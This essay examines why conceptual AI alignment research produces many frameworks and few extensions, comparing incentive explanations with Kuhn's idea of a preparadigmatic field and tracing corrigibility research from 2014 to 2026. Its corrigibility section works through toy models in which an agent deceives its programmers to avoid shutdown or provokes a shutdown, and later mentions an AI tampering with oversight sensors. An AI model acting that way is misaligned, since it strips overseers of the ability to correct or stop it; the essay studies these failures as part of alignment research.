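# Why alignment frameworks multiply: incentives or an immature problem?

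## What exactly needs explaining about the number of alignment frameworks?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Most of this work today is experimental. Researchers train a model, test how it behaves and look at what goes on inside it. A smaller part, conceptual alignment work, relies mainly on argument, definition and mathematics. It mostly concerns AI systems more capable than any that now exist, which is one reason researchers in this area run few experiments. One branch of it, agent foundations, is the theoretical study of what an agent is. The essay *Agent foundations* compares this branch to Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation. According to the essay, Turing wanted to understand computing well enough to build better computers, and he was doing neither mathematics for its own sake nor ordinary experimental science.

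Much conceptual work appears on two websites. LessWrong is a public forum for essays on reasoning and AI, where members post, comment and vote. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for research posts on alignment. Some of the work also goes to workshops and academic journals.

A common complaint about conceptual alignment work is that researchers propose new frameworks faster than anyone builds on the old ones. One explanation is incentives, since attention, status and money go to novelty. The other is that the field is preparadigmatic, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for, roughly, a field where researchers haven't yet agreed on problems or standards. On that view, starting afresh is reasonable. Both explanations assume the complaint is right, but it is less clear than it sounds.

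### Frameworks, extensions and three separate complaints

In this report, a framework is a set of concepts and assumptions for stating and attacking the alignment problem. For example, shard theory models an agent's motives as competing influences that training has built up, and infra-Bayesianism generalises probability theory for agents whose world is too complicated for them to model exactly. A research agenda is a continuing line of work by a person or group, usually based on one framework.

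An extension takes an earlier framework's definitions or results and proves, tests, repairs or refutes something in them. Refutation counts because it shows which ideas fail. Citing a framework or borrowing its vocabulary is not enough. Work becomes cumulative when researchers extend earlier extensions, so that later results depend on earlier ones, including refutations.

People who object to the number of alignment frameworks may mean that there are many of them, that few get extended, or that old ideas keep coming back under new names. These are separate complaints, since a field with fifty frameworks could still extend them all. The number alone seems the least interesting, because a growing field with a hard problem would produce many proposals under almost any theory of how research works. The real puzzle is the low rate of extension, which both the incentives explanation and the immature-problem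 explanation are meant to account for.

Renaming makes the other two harder to count. If someone continues an old line of work under a new title, a casual count finds two frameworks and no extension instead of one framework and one extension. Examples are easy to find, at least on the engineering side. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), part of an annual survey of the field, describes "deliberative alignment", a method of training models to reason about written safety rules, as "Constitutional AI, redux", after an earlier method that also trained models on written principles. The same survey asks whether the new reasoning models amount to "the revenge of factored cognition", an older idea about splitting hard questions into small steps. It also renames "prosaic alignment" as "iterative alignment", on the ground that a label should be one that the people it covers would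 accept.

The reverse also happens, with one name covering many things. The survey reproduces a list by Grietzer and Jha of six separate problems that people call "alignment", from preventing a takeover by AI agents to making AI reasoning intelligible. Two frameworks that look like rivals may address different problems on that list, in which case there is no reason to expect one to extend the other.

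### Corrigibility, 2014 to 2026

Looking at a single case makes it easier to judge whether a piece of work extends an earlier one. Corrigibility is a good case because it has a clear beginning. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was for years the main center of conceptual alignment work, announced corrigibility as "a new problem area" in *New paper* (2014), a blog post published that October.

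*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) reduced the problem to a toy version with a shutdown button. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and the task is to find a function that meets five conditions. The agent must have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button. It must have no incentive to prevent a press, and none to cause one. It may have an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

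The simplest attempt joins two utility functions. While nobody presses the button, the agent scores by its normal function. Once somebody does, it scores a fixed amount *c* for shutting down and less for anything else. The agent's behavior then depends on *c*. In a made-up example, the agent's ordinary course of action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and somebody presses it half the time. Deceiving the programmers is worth 9 if nobody presses it, but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. The ordinary course scores 5 + 0.5*c* on average and deception scores 8.1 + 0.1*c*, so the agent deceives whenever *c* is below 7.75. A third course, also worth 9 without a press, provokes the programmers into pressing the button nine times in ten. It scores 0.9 + 0.9*c* on average, which beats the ordinary course once *c* exceeds 10.25.

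Soares and colleagues prove both failures in general. The agent pays to avoid a press whenever

δ(*v* − *c*) > *p*χ,

where δ is the fall in the probability of a press, *v* the value of the manipulative action if no press comes, χ what that action costs compared with the default, and *p* the probability of no press under the default. A low enough *c* always satisfies this, and a high enough *c* produces the opposite fault. Setting *c* equal to the best score available without a press (10 in the example) removes both incentives in the toy case. The general version of this trick, which Armstrong developed, is utility indifference: the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses. None of the proposals that the paper examines demonstrably meets all five conditions, and its abstract leaves the problem "wide-open".

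So the founding paper supplied a test and reported that its own candidates had not passed it. MIRI evidently meant to build on that paper. Its research proposal, *Corrigibility in AI systems*, sets out three phases of work. The first is to develop a framework for studying corrigible agents, and the second is to prove formal results about methods for building them.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) is an early extension of the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a rival framework in which the machine is uncertain about the human's goals and learns them from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved theorems about when such a machine would accept being switched off. The 2017 paper applies the conditions from *Corrigibility* to these machines and constructs cases where an error in the reward function leads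 to violations of four of them. The earlier theorems still hold, but only for a system whose designers made no mistakes, which is when a shutdown button matters least. A standard from one framework thus exposed a weakness in another. The paper also tried to implement utility indifference in CIRL, a problem left over from 2015, but did not resolve it.

How much other work followed in those years depends on how strictly one counts. In the LessWrong thread *Question: MIRI Corrigibility Agenda*, Holtman, who wrote a paper on corrigibility in 2019, described his search for related work. He set aside papers that merely mentioned corrigibility or described the problem without contributing towards a solution, and was surprised by how few remained. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) counts more generously, listing a dozen papers on the shutdown problem and related problems, eight of them from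 2015 to 2018. Thornley nevertheless still calls the literature "nascent" nine years after the first paper.

Meanwhile, the meaning of "corrigibility" was becoming looser. Holtman had to specify that his reading list covered corrigibility in senses close to the 2015 definition. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as requiring an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, a definition that no longer mentions the shutdown button. It is hard to tell whether a redefinition like this sharpens the old concept or quietly replaces it, so readers have to check which of the old results still apply.

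Thornley's own paper is plainly an extension of the 2015 paper on the shutdown problem. Thornley examines how much of that paper's negative results depend on the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. He imagines an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability *g*. The agent can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability, or try to cause one, which raises it. The first theorem states that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The second suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third states that patient agents will make sacrifices early on to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will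 sacrifice more.

Thornley states in a footnote that these theorems cover a wider class of agents than those of 2015 but concern a narrower property. Corrigibility in the original sense also requires the agent to repair the button and to let its makers modify it. An agent that is certain to leave the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so each condition is a possible place to look for a solution. Thornley went through them and found none whose violation was clearly both feasible in a useful agent and helpful for shutdown.

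Other people can work with a list like that. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates six of Thornley's assumptions and the first theorem, then examines whether the argument supports the thesis that shutting down advanced agents will be catastrophically difficult. Thornley has also continued the work. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on turning any record of an AI agent's actions into a test of shutdown behaviour, cites two of the follow-ups, one with four co-authors.

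A second line of work builds directly on the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises that paper's result to decision problems in which the agent acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. The agent has an off action, which yields zero reward from then on, and another action that tampers with its reward, fixing it at more than twice the normal maximum. No single reward function whose discounted sum the agent maximises can satisfy all five of the 2015 criteria across this class of problems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the shutdown problem much as Thornley does, but treats it inside assistance games, the family of models that includes CIRL. Nayebi (2026), in a workshop paper, still restates the five 2015 criteria as the definition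 of corrigibility.

In *0. CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), which opens a series of posts, MIRI researcher Max Harms argues that developers should make corrigibility the only thing they train an AI to pursue, and that adding it to a list of other desirable properties is likely a bad idea. In the 2015 problem, the agent had an ordinary goal and corrigibility constrained how it pursued that goal, as the fifth condition required. CAST has no separate goal to protect. Harms offers a new account of what corrigibility is and does not repair the old model, though his proposal could be read as a reply to the 2015 theorems, whose trouble comes from an agent choosing between two sources of value.

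Harms did engage with earlier work, devoting a long instalment of the series to what others had written about corrigibility. Thornley then disputed parts of it in the comments, corrected several points of decision theory, and got some concessions. The exchange was much like peer review, except that it produced a comment thread and no amended result that others could cite. Nor has anyone done much to test the proposal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it.

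In 2026 a LessWrong commenter who had surveyed agent foundations for a talk at a university in Tokyo used corrigibility to illustrate a wider problem. The commenter wrote that even when somebody makes progress, the field lacks a good way of building on it, and that its research programmes mostly proceed separately. This seems only partly fair to corrigibility, which has several good extensions, but most of the extensions build directly on work from 2015 rather than on each other. *Core Safety Values*, for instance, presents its result as a generalisation of Soares and colleagues and of a 2016 discussion by Orseau and Armstrong, and does not mention Thornley's theorems in that description. The longest chain in the examples above has three links, from Soares and colleagues to Thornley to the people now working on Thornley's theorems, and it took eleven years. Corrigibility is also a favourable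 case, since few other frameworks began with numbered conditions that a later author could check.

### What the annual counts measure

The Shallow review, which the consultancy Arb Research compiles, is the nearest thing to a census of the whole field. According to its 2025 *Methodology* page, the review linked to about 200 papers and posts in its 2023 edition, about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. (Another line on the same page puts the 2025 figure at about 700.) The compilers sorted the 2025 material into roughly 70 research agendas, and they list agendas they know to be inactive under a separate heading, the Graveyard.

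Most of the increase in these figures probably comes from a change in how the compilers searched. Their own explanation is "We looked harder and the field has grown", and they estimate the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links in 2024 would have become 360 in 2025. The change in method could plausibly account for the remaining 440. For 2025 the team collected all arXiv papers with certain phrases in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 researchers, all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts under the "AI" tag. They used language models to filter the results, then checked them by hand. They also spent about two hours on each entry, compared with about one the year before.

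The figure of 70 agendas is even less firm. The compilers say that similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may define an agenda. They split and merged entries as they went, changed the top-level division of the field from the previous year, and describe the result as specific to 2025. They also call the new agendas "less charisma-based and more about solution type". Two researchers with similar ideas and separate followings may get separate entries when agendas are grouped around prominent people but share one when they are grouped by type of solution, so the count can fall even if no one has built on anyone else's work.

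Many agendas in the Shallow review are not frameworks. One of its largest entries, iterative alignment, covers the routine adjustment of models by the companies that make them, and the review describes it as leaderless and unselfconscious. The review also acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. It is most likely to miss early conceptual proposals. A new entry also doesn't necessarily indicate neglect elsewhere. For example, emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly, was new in the 2025 review and had already led to a stream of follow-up work.

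None of these counts measures how often one framework builds on another. To measure that, someone would have to take a sample of frameworks, follow the citations to each paper and the backlinks to each forum post, and read the citing work, since many citations are only acknowledgements. Holtman's search did this on a small scale, for one concept and up to 2019. The Shallow review used the same tools, LessWrong backlinks and Google Scholar's citation lists, but to find critiques. It reports that technical critiques are "somewhat rare" and warns that its coverage is probably very incomplete. A technical critique usually qualifies as an extension under the definition above, so this is weak evidence that few frameworks get extended. A proper study would also need a rule for renamed ideas, because counting each continuation under a new title as a new framework would understate the rate of extension.

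## How could forum attention and funding produce new frameworks instead of extensions?

People who blame incentives have mostly made their case piecemeal in forum comments, which together describe a causal chain. Readers vote for posts they can follow without background, and a post that starts from scratch is easier to follow than one that fixes someone else's theorem. If a new framework catches on, its author becomes known for it. Funders who give short grants want a proposal they can tell apart from the rest. Forums also have no referees to make authors find existing work and explain how their own relates to it.

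### Votes and names

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum rank posts and users by karma, the score they earn from readers' votes. This could work against extensions even if every voter is sincere. Suppose 1,000 people read a forum and 40 of them know infra-Bayesianism well. If all 40 vote for a proof that repairs one of its results, the proof earns 40 votes. A post that introduces a new framework in plain language earns 100 votes if only one reader in ten likes it, so it ranks above the proof even though everyone competent to judge the proof voted for it.

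Some forum users say that votes do work this way. A LessWrong member who was trying to get into agent foundations wrote that upvotes are a more distorted signal than acceptance of a paper, because popularity and accessibility affect them. Another commenter complained that a post had high karma on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum even though it reached its correct conclusion through an invalid argument, as readers had explained in the comments. The commenter attributed the karma to the author's fame and to readers' agreement with the conclusion. This commenter had argued against the post at the time and is hardly neutral, but if the complaint is right, the Alignment Forum's narrower membership doesn't fix the problem.

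Shard theory is the usual example in discussions of names. One commenter, who thought most of its claims true or nearly so, wrote that almost all the true ones had appeared earlier, mainly in work on active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston in which an agent perceives and acts to reduce the errors in its predictions. By this account, shard theory contributed names that stuck, such as "shards", and enough posts, votes and conversations to make the ideas visible. Some people at AI companies then started thinking about the mathematical structure of human values, which the commenter considers an important problem.

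A second commenter called shard theory mostly "a sexy name" for the researcher Steve Byrnes' picture of drives in the brain, plus some suggestive language about shards as agents and some claims about AI. The two commenters agree that shard theory largely renames older ideas but disagree about which ones, so it may be partly a synthesis. Either way, the name seems to have helped, since ideas that had been available for years got attention once they had a catchy label and a group promoting them. So even a researcher who doesn't care about credit and only wants an idea to be used would have a reason to coin a name.

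### Publishing without referees

A commenter gave the most direct statement of the incentive explanation, writing that alignment researchers fail to "stack", meaning to build on earlier work. Academics have to stack if they can, the commenter wrote, because somebody who reinvents a concept in a slightly more elegant form must still relate it to the original to get the paper published. Without this requirement, researchers reinvent things, because most find that more fun than reviewing the literature and it earns "more karma". The commenter's example is again Friston. Had alignment researchers built on his work, the commenter argued, they might have understood agency, and the predictive systems they now call "simulators", several years sooner.

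The same comment concedes at the start that the failure to stack is mostly due to the nature of the domain, which leaves forum culture and its incentives a smaller share of the blame. The example also calls for caution because the first complaint about shard theory names the same neglected literature, so the two comments may not be independent. People who favour active inference will also naturally blame the forum for the theory's neglect before they blame the theory itself.

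In a comment on the LessWrong post *publish or perish*, a researcher who had just moved over from neuroscience argued that Alignment Forum-style publication has all the virtues of peer review without the big drawbacks. Forum readers respond in public and much sooner, whereas experts discuss journal articles in private. On this view, rigour is a separate matter, and tags could distinguish careful work from quick notes.

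Forum feedback does seem faster than journal review. Thornley's exchange with Harms over corrigibility produced corrections that a journal might have taken months to deliver. But commenters, unlike referees, can't hold a paper back until its author has dealt with the earlier literature. By the time a reader points out a precursor, the post is already up and collecting votes, and the author can ignore the comment.

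Another commenter put the blame on weak standards. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have nothing like the established standards of machine learning, the argument goes, so trends, personality and celebrity do more to decide which research people admire. The field was also growing fast, and researchers could gain a great deal of status by publishing quickly and claiming large contributions. The commenter listed what such a field rewards:

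- new research directions and "new cool terminology";
- mathematics that impresses readers but is too low-level to support a useful claim;
- complex philosophical insights with no empirical work behind them;
- approval from insiders.

Only the first item clearly favours new frameworks. Impressive mathematics that supports no useful claim could just as well extend an existing framework, and a newcomer who wants insiders' approval would probably do best to work within an insider's framework. Weak standards may let rewards for things other than correctness take over, but they don't explain why those rewards would go to novelty in particular.

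Another participant in the same discussion offered a rule of thumb for when alignment researchers should be rigorous. A loose presentation is fine for a highly novel idea, because its author is still asking whether the idea is promising at all. Formal definitions or experiments are needed once there is a large literature in which people talk past each other. The participant's example was the literature on mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a model that pursues goals of its own. This advice is sensible, and careful people might well follow it, but it makes a new framework easier to publish than an extension, since only the extension has to be rigorous. That seems a more plausible cause of a surplus of frameworks than celebrity, because it doesn't require anyone to be vain.

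Academic referees also probably would not simply reverse the effect. The same participant complained that machine learning researchers overemphasize an "algorithmic contribution" and so undervalue careful evaluation of existing methods. Referees can require citations to earlier work and still insist on something new.

### Attacks on other people's paradigms

Another commenter described a different reward, in reply to the remark that most people doing MIRI-style research think most others doing it are going about it all wrong. The commenter said that researchers in a field without a paradigm can either find what is wrong with somebody else's paradigm or find a useful new one, and that forum readers reward the first much more. The commenter compared the result to "a bunch of crabs in a bucket" and added that after reading about 20 such attacks, one can be fairly sure how the next will go. The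 commenter, who mainly published papers, saw much less of this behavior in academic-style papers on alignment.

This testimony supports the incentive explanation less than it first appears to. If attacks are rewarded more than new paradigms, ambitious researchers should write attacks, and the number of frameworks should stay low. An attack that refuted a particular result would count as an extension, but a post arguing that a rival's whole approach is misguided usually gives later researchers nothing so specific. The commenter's remark about predictability suggests that most of the attacks were of this broad kind, as does the Shallow review's report that technical critiques seem somewhat rare.

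Attacks might still discourage extension indirectly. Someone who extends another person's framework has to answer its critics, while the founder keeps most of the credit. Someone who starts a new framework also faces criticism but gets the credit. The commenter doesn't make this argument, and one comment wouldn't be enough to establish it.

### What short grants reward

The link about funding has the weakest support in the chain. None of the commenters quoted so far reports a funder who preferred a new framework to an extension, so the idea is mostly an inference. Someone reading many short applications can quickly see that a proposal is different from the others, but would need to know an existing framework well to see why repairing it matters.

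Short funding also leaves little time for background reading. The LessWrong member trying to enter agent foundations advised others to save enough to live on for three to 12 months. Three months might be enough for someone who had already read much of the material and made substantial progress, and getting funded could still take another month or two. Those who failed would have gained no skills or credibility useful elsewhere. On that schedule, a person who spends two months learning somebody else's framework has little time left to prove anything in it. Developing a good new framework also takes a long time, but sketching an attractive one may not.

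A commenter speaking for MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, denied that its curriculum endorsed "maximizing originality" and said it emphasised broad knowledge, technical depth and careful investigation of how one knows things. According to another comment about the programme's approach, new research directions often emerge from working repeatedly on old ones. These comments are only modest evidence against the funding link, because what a programme teaches may differ from what its selectors or later funders reward.

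Researchers could get better evidence about votes by comparing the karma of posts that introduce frameworks with that of posts that extend them, allowing for how well known each author is. For grants, they could compare length and how often funders renew them. Nobody appears to have published either comparison, although the forums display every post's score. For now, the evidence is testimony, much of it from people who were unhappy with the forums or preferred a neglected alternative.

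### Incentives that pull away from conceptual work

Two well-known critics of the field also blame incentives but describe nearly the opposite effect. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thinks they work on easy problems and avoid the ones that are plausible bottlenecks to human survival. His essay is about how this happened, and he says he won't try to persuade those who disagree that it did.

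Wentworth answers mainly with a story about two newcomers, each with a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its human overseers couldn't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. He produces some toy results that, in Wentworth's opinion, bring nobody closer to solving a bottleneck problem. But the results are tangible, so Bob carries on. Funders keep paying him because it is much easier to measure whether he has produced something than whether he has helped humanity survive.

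Wentworth tells a similar story about companies. The head of an AI company wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. He consults two serious thinkers, one whose views rule out racing and one whose views might permit it if interpreted loosely, and he adopts the second thinker's views.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because many newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. His third example of a newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Some failures would then be undetectable, so nobody could learn from them by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether one could do without accurate sensor feedback, sees no place to start, and goes back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards, for example by saying that a simplified version of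 the problem will make useful progress at the margin, but usually she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) is a history rather than a model like Wentworth's. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes how what he calls "pragmatic alignment" took over. By this he means a circle of people who accepted arguments of the form "this work will make advanced AI go better" and almost never called out those who misused them. Around 2018 there were three proposals for scalable oversight: Christiano's iterated amplification, Irving's debate, and Leike's recursive reward modelling. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. Ngo thinks the three proposals may have been equivalent.

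Ngo says the engineering that followed had little to do with the theory. The researchers behind the proposals worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and which companies later used to turn language models into chatbots. They had justified this work as a first step towards the next stage of scalable oversight, but Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next stage never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, neither of which went far, and he considers debate the only one of the three proposals with substantive theoretical results. He thinks money, prestige and closeness to power helped make the justifications persuasive, and admits that such motives were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Others who were there disagree, including Christiano, who has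 published a defence of his work on human feedback that Ngo finds unconvincing.

If Wentworth and Ngo are right, incentives should reduce the number of conceptual frameworks, since people leave conceptual work before they have proposed any. One supporter of agent foundations recalled a conference session on AI safety with about 12 tables, each for a different topic. Nearly all were full, but the agent foundations table had two people.

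The main puzzle is why so few frameworks get extended, and researchers leaving a problem could explain this even if novelty earned no reward. Alice spent months learning one problem well enough to see why it is hard, which is the kind of preparation needed to extend a framework, and then she left. If she had written up exactly where she got stuck, that might also have counted as an extension, but funders in this story don't pay for such write-ups. In Ngo's history, three overlapping proposals stayed mostly undeveloped because the people best placed to develop them were building something else. This left several frameworks with little built on them, although nobody involved had gained by being original.

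### Can both effects hold at once?

Forum attention and funding can produce new frameworks if they act on different people. Companies and grant-makers offer newcomers money and a career for tangible results, which mostly means experiments. Researchers who stay in conceptual work have less money and fewer jobs to compete for, so attention and reputation on the forums may matter more to them. Funding would then reduce the number of conceptual researchers, while forum attention would lead those who remain to propose more frameworks each. The two might even reinforce each other. If 20 of the 40 infra-Bayesians in the example above take jobs at AI companies, the proof can earn at most 20 votes, while the plain-language post loses very few.

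If incentives can explain both a rise and a fall in the number of frameworks, neither outcome is evidence for the incentive explanation. To be testable, the explanation should be limited to the claim that people already committed to conceptual work would extend each other's frameworks more if karma, reputation and grants rewarded it.

Even for this group, it is hard to separate the effect of rewards from the effect of conviction. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) wants alignment auditing to become a science whose progress shows up as rising scores. Ngo objected in the comments that such a science is a contradiction in terms. He wrote that great science comes from new models or ontologies that nobody can compare quantitatively with the old ones. A community whose prominent members believe this will admire new frameworks whatever its voting system, so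 its votes might reflect the belief and do little to cause it.

### Researchers who care more about the outcome than their careers

One objection is that alignment researchers aren't careerists. The commenter who complained about terminology and status also raised this, noting that people in the field tend to think AI safety is the most important research question ever. Most of them wouldn't publish something just to advance themselves if it took attention from more promising work. Ngo is harsh about the field's record, but he writes that alignment researchers think about their effect on the world more seriously and earnestly than any community of similar size. In the discussion under his essay, one researcher claimed they could earn perhaps ten times as much by helping to make AI systems more capable, but said they preferred not to die. Someone with that attitude seems unlikely to invent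 a term just to gain karma.

In Wentworth's model, Bob believes in his work, and so do the people who fund him. Selection can change the composition of a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 researchers propose their own frameworks, another 50 extend other people's, and none of them switches. If funders renew 80% of the first group each year and 50% of the second, about 26 of the first group and six of the second will remain after three years. Most of the field would then be proposing new frameworks, though no one had acted from ambition. These renewal rates are invented, and real ones might favour neither group.

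The second reply is that incentives change what people believe. A member of ACS, a group that studies agents made up of other agents, argued this in the discussion of *What just happened?*. In this member's view, most people come to believe that whatever rewards them also helps, rather than knowingly giving up the outcome they care about for status, and intelligence only gives them better justifications. Another participant objected that not everyone rationalises, since at least one person in the discussion was plainly putting survival before money. The ACS member agreed that some people can manage this, and claimed to know tens of them, but thought it was too much to ask of most.

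The ACS member also wrote that, at a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out intermediate steps. They decided not to write these up and returned to theory. Afterwards the group had trouble keeping people and getting funding, whereas pursuing those ideas might have brought growth and fame. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken", the member wrote. This is one group's account of its own difficulties, but it is more specific than anything the commenters offer about rewards for novelty. It also supports Wentworth and Ngo, because the group seems to have suffered for staying in theory. The account gives no reason to think that a new framework would have helped the group more than an extension of an old one.

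The reply about beliefs also applies to frameworks. A researcher who enjoys inventing concepts and gets votes for it could come to believe sincerely that the existing frameworks are hopeless and that the problem needs a fresh start. This is hard to use as evidence for the incentive explanation, because the researcher may be right. If alignment has no agreed problems or standards to build on, someone who didn't care about votes would reach the same conclusion.

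## What does it mean to call alignment preparadigmatic, and why would that multiply frameworks?

The word "preparadigmatic" comes from a theory of how research fields mature that Kuhn set out in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962.

### How a field gets its first paradigm

One of Kuhn's examples is the study of light before Newton. One school thought light was particles coming from objects, another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third thought the medium interacted with something coming out of the eye. Each school concentrated on the observations its own theory explained best, and either patched the theory to cover other observations or left them for later. Writers on optics could take no common beliefs for granted, so each "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations". Each could choose his evidence fairly freely, and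 often wrote as much to answer other schools as to investigate light. Newton drew on their concepts and techniques. Kuhn considers these writers scientists, but thinks their work added up to something less than science.

A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, begins as an achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, while leaving them plenty of problems to solve. It usually comes from one of the existing schools, as Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity did. The theory wins because it does better than its rivals on a few problems that researchers already consider acute, though it never explains all the facts. At first it is mostly a promise of further success. The next generation takes it up, the older schools dwindle, and the profession ignores anyone who holds out.

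Kuhn calls research done once a field has a paradigm "normal science" and compares its problems to puzzles. Researchers can assume that a puzzle has a solution, unlike a random mix of pieces from two jigsaw boxes, which may not fit together. Rules also limit what counts as a solution, so a child who scatters the pieces of one jigsaw into a prettier picture hasn't solved it. Kuhn's scientific example is the moon's motion, which eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances, which would have meant a new framework. Others kept the law, and in 1750 one of them extended the existing framework by finding out how to apply it to the moon. Scientists could justify the long wait because Newton's laws had already worked so well elsewhere.

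A field without a paradigm can still make progress, but Kuhn writes that it is very hard to see except within schools. He gives the example of philosophy, where people who deny that there is progress point out that Aristotelians still exist, not that Aristotelians have failed to improve their own views. So his account explains why rival schools don't build on each other, but not why members of one school would neglect its work. Kuhn also assumes that a school has members, so a framework that only its author uses hardly counts as one.

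### What alignment lacks

A well-posed problem has agreed terms, an agreed criterion of success and a way to check a proposed answer. Complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a computation needs, has many such problems. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who has written about how the field produces knowledge, contrasts it with alignment. Someone with basic training can recognise the kind of result in a complexity paper, such as a lower bound on the time a task takes, without knowing who wrote it. When Shimi tried to classify a new alignment post, the most useful clues he had were the author's name and a few keywords.

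Shimi reduces alignment to the instruction "Make AIs well-behaved" and splits it into three questions researchers have to answer: which AI systems they mean, what "well-behaved" means, and how to make those systems behave that way. He thinks any proposed method depends on at least partial answers to the first two, even if its author doesn't state them.

Three of his examples show how much those answers can differ. Iterated amplification, a scalable oversight proposal, assumes a deep learning model that answers questions. "Well-behaved" means answering as a person would if they could consult many copies of themselves. Logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, assumes an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. "Well-behaved" here includes being sensibly uncertain about mathematics. An impossibility result by Stuart Armstrong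 and Sören Mindermann assumes a system trained by reinforcement learning that should act in line with observed human behaviour.

A result under one set of assumptions may mean little under another, so none of these three easily extends the others. If researchers take seriously four pictures of future AI and five meanings of "well-behaved", they have 20 versions of the problem, and each might need its own framework.

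Even what counts as solving the whole problem is unsettled. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, for example by never building superintelligent agents, and from handling it without getting the main benefits of superintelligence. Its author calls this definition of solving "somewhat deviant", partly because it doesn't assume that the AI systems share human values.

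Checking an answer is harder still. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, warns that unchecked assumptions hamper science and engineering. Researchers usually assume that they can study a phenomenon directly and that they can safely try again if they fail. Both assumptions may be false for the AI systems that most worry alignment researchers. Elsewhere, Shimi compares solving alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet.

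In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a supporter of agent foundations argued that nobody can experiment on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before it exists, and that experiments probably wouldn't be much use afterwards. The commenter concluded that nobody knows if almost all of today's experimental safety work is relevant, and would rather mostly fail at problems that matter than succeed at ones that probably don't.

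Others thought this went too far. One participant replied that the kind of superintelligence people end up with will probably depend on how they get there, so current systems should offer useful information about it. The commenter who had surveyed agent foundations for the talk in Tokyo asked why nobody was testing its theories on existing language models. Researchers could test whether Gemini updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian reasoner, or look for shards emerging as a model trains. These theories supposedly apply to any agent, so finding that they don't fit would be informative. If the commenter is right, some checks are missing because nobody has tried them.

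Some parts of alignment are better posed than others. The 2015 shutdown problem has defined terms, five conditions and proofs that anyone with the training can check. But it is unclear whether solving the toy version would help with a real system.

Shimi argues against choosing a single set of definitions for the field. A shared paradigm for a basic concept such as agency might take decades or centuries to yield anything useful for alignment, and fixing one definition of the problem now might lead everyone to make steady progress towards the wrong thing. He prefers to keep several definitions side by side, with each proposed solution stating which it assumes. A reader replied that this was itself an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic, and Shimi basically agreed.

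### Why a fresh start might be the better bet

These gaps support an argument for new frameworks that doesn't depend on votes or vanity:

1. Without agreed terms and checks, researchers can't tell which existing frameworks are sound.
2. The frameworks rest on very different assumptions, so most are probably wrong at the base or aimed at the wrong problem.
3. Adding to a framework is worth little if its base is wrong. A new theorem in infra-Bayesianism may not help much if future AI systems are nothing like the agents it describes.
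4. A new framework can avoid the errors of the old ones, and if it succeeds, others can build on it for years.
5. A researcher who cares only about solving alignment may therefore do better to start again.

The fourth step is the weak one. Someone who proposes a new framework has no better way to check it than anyone else, so it is probably wrong too, though for different reasons. Starting again makes more sense for someone who has learned why the existing frameworks fail, or who has an approach that nobody has tried. Whether it is better to start again or to keep working on an existing framework depends on each option's chance of success, which nobody has measured.

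The argument also applies only to work that adds to a framework. If most frameworks are fundamentally wrong, showing exactly where one fails could save other people years of work, so refutations should be especially valuable in a preparadigmatic field. Defenders of the explanation could reply that refutations are rare for the same reason that frameworks are shaky, since rivals can't agree on what would refute a framework. That seems plausible for an informal picture of how minds work, but less so for a theory written out in mathematics.

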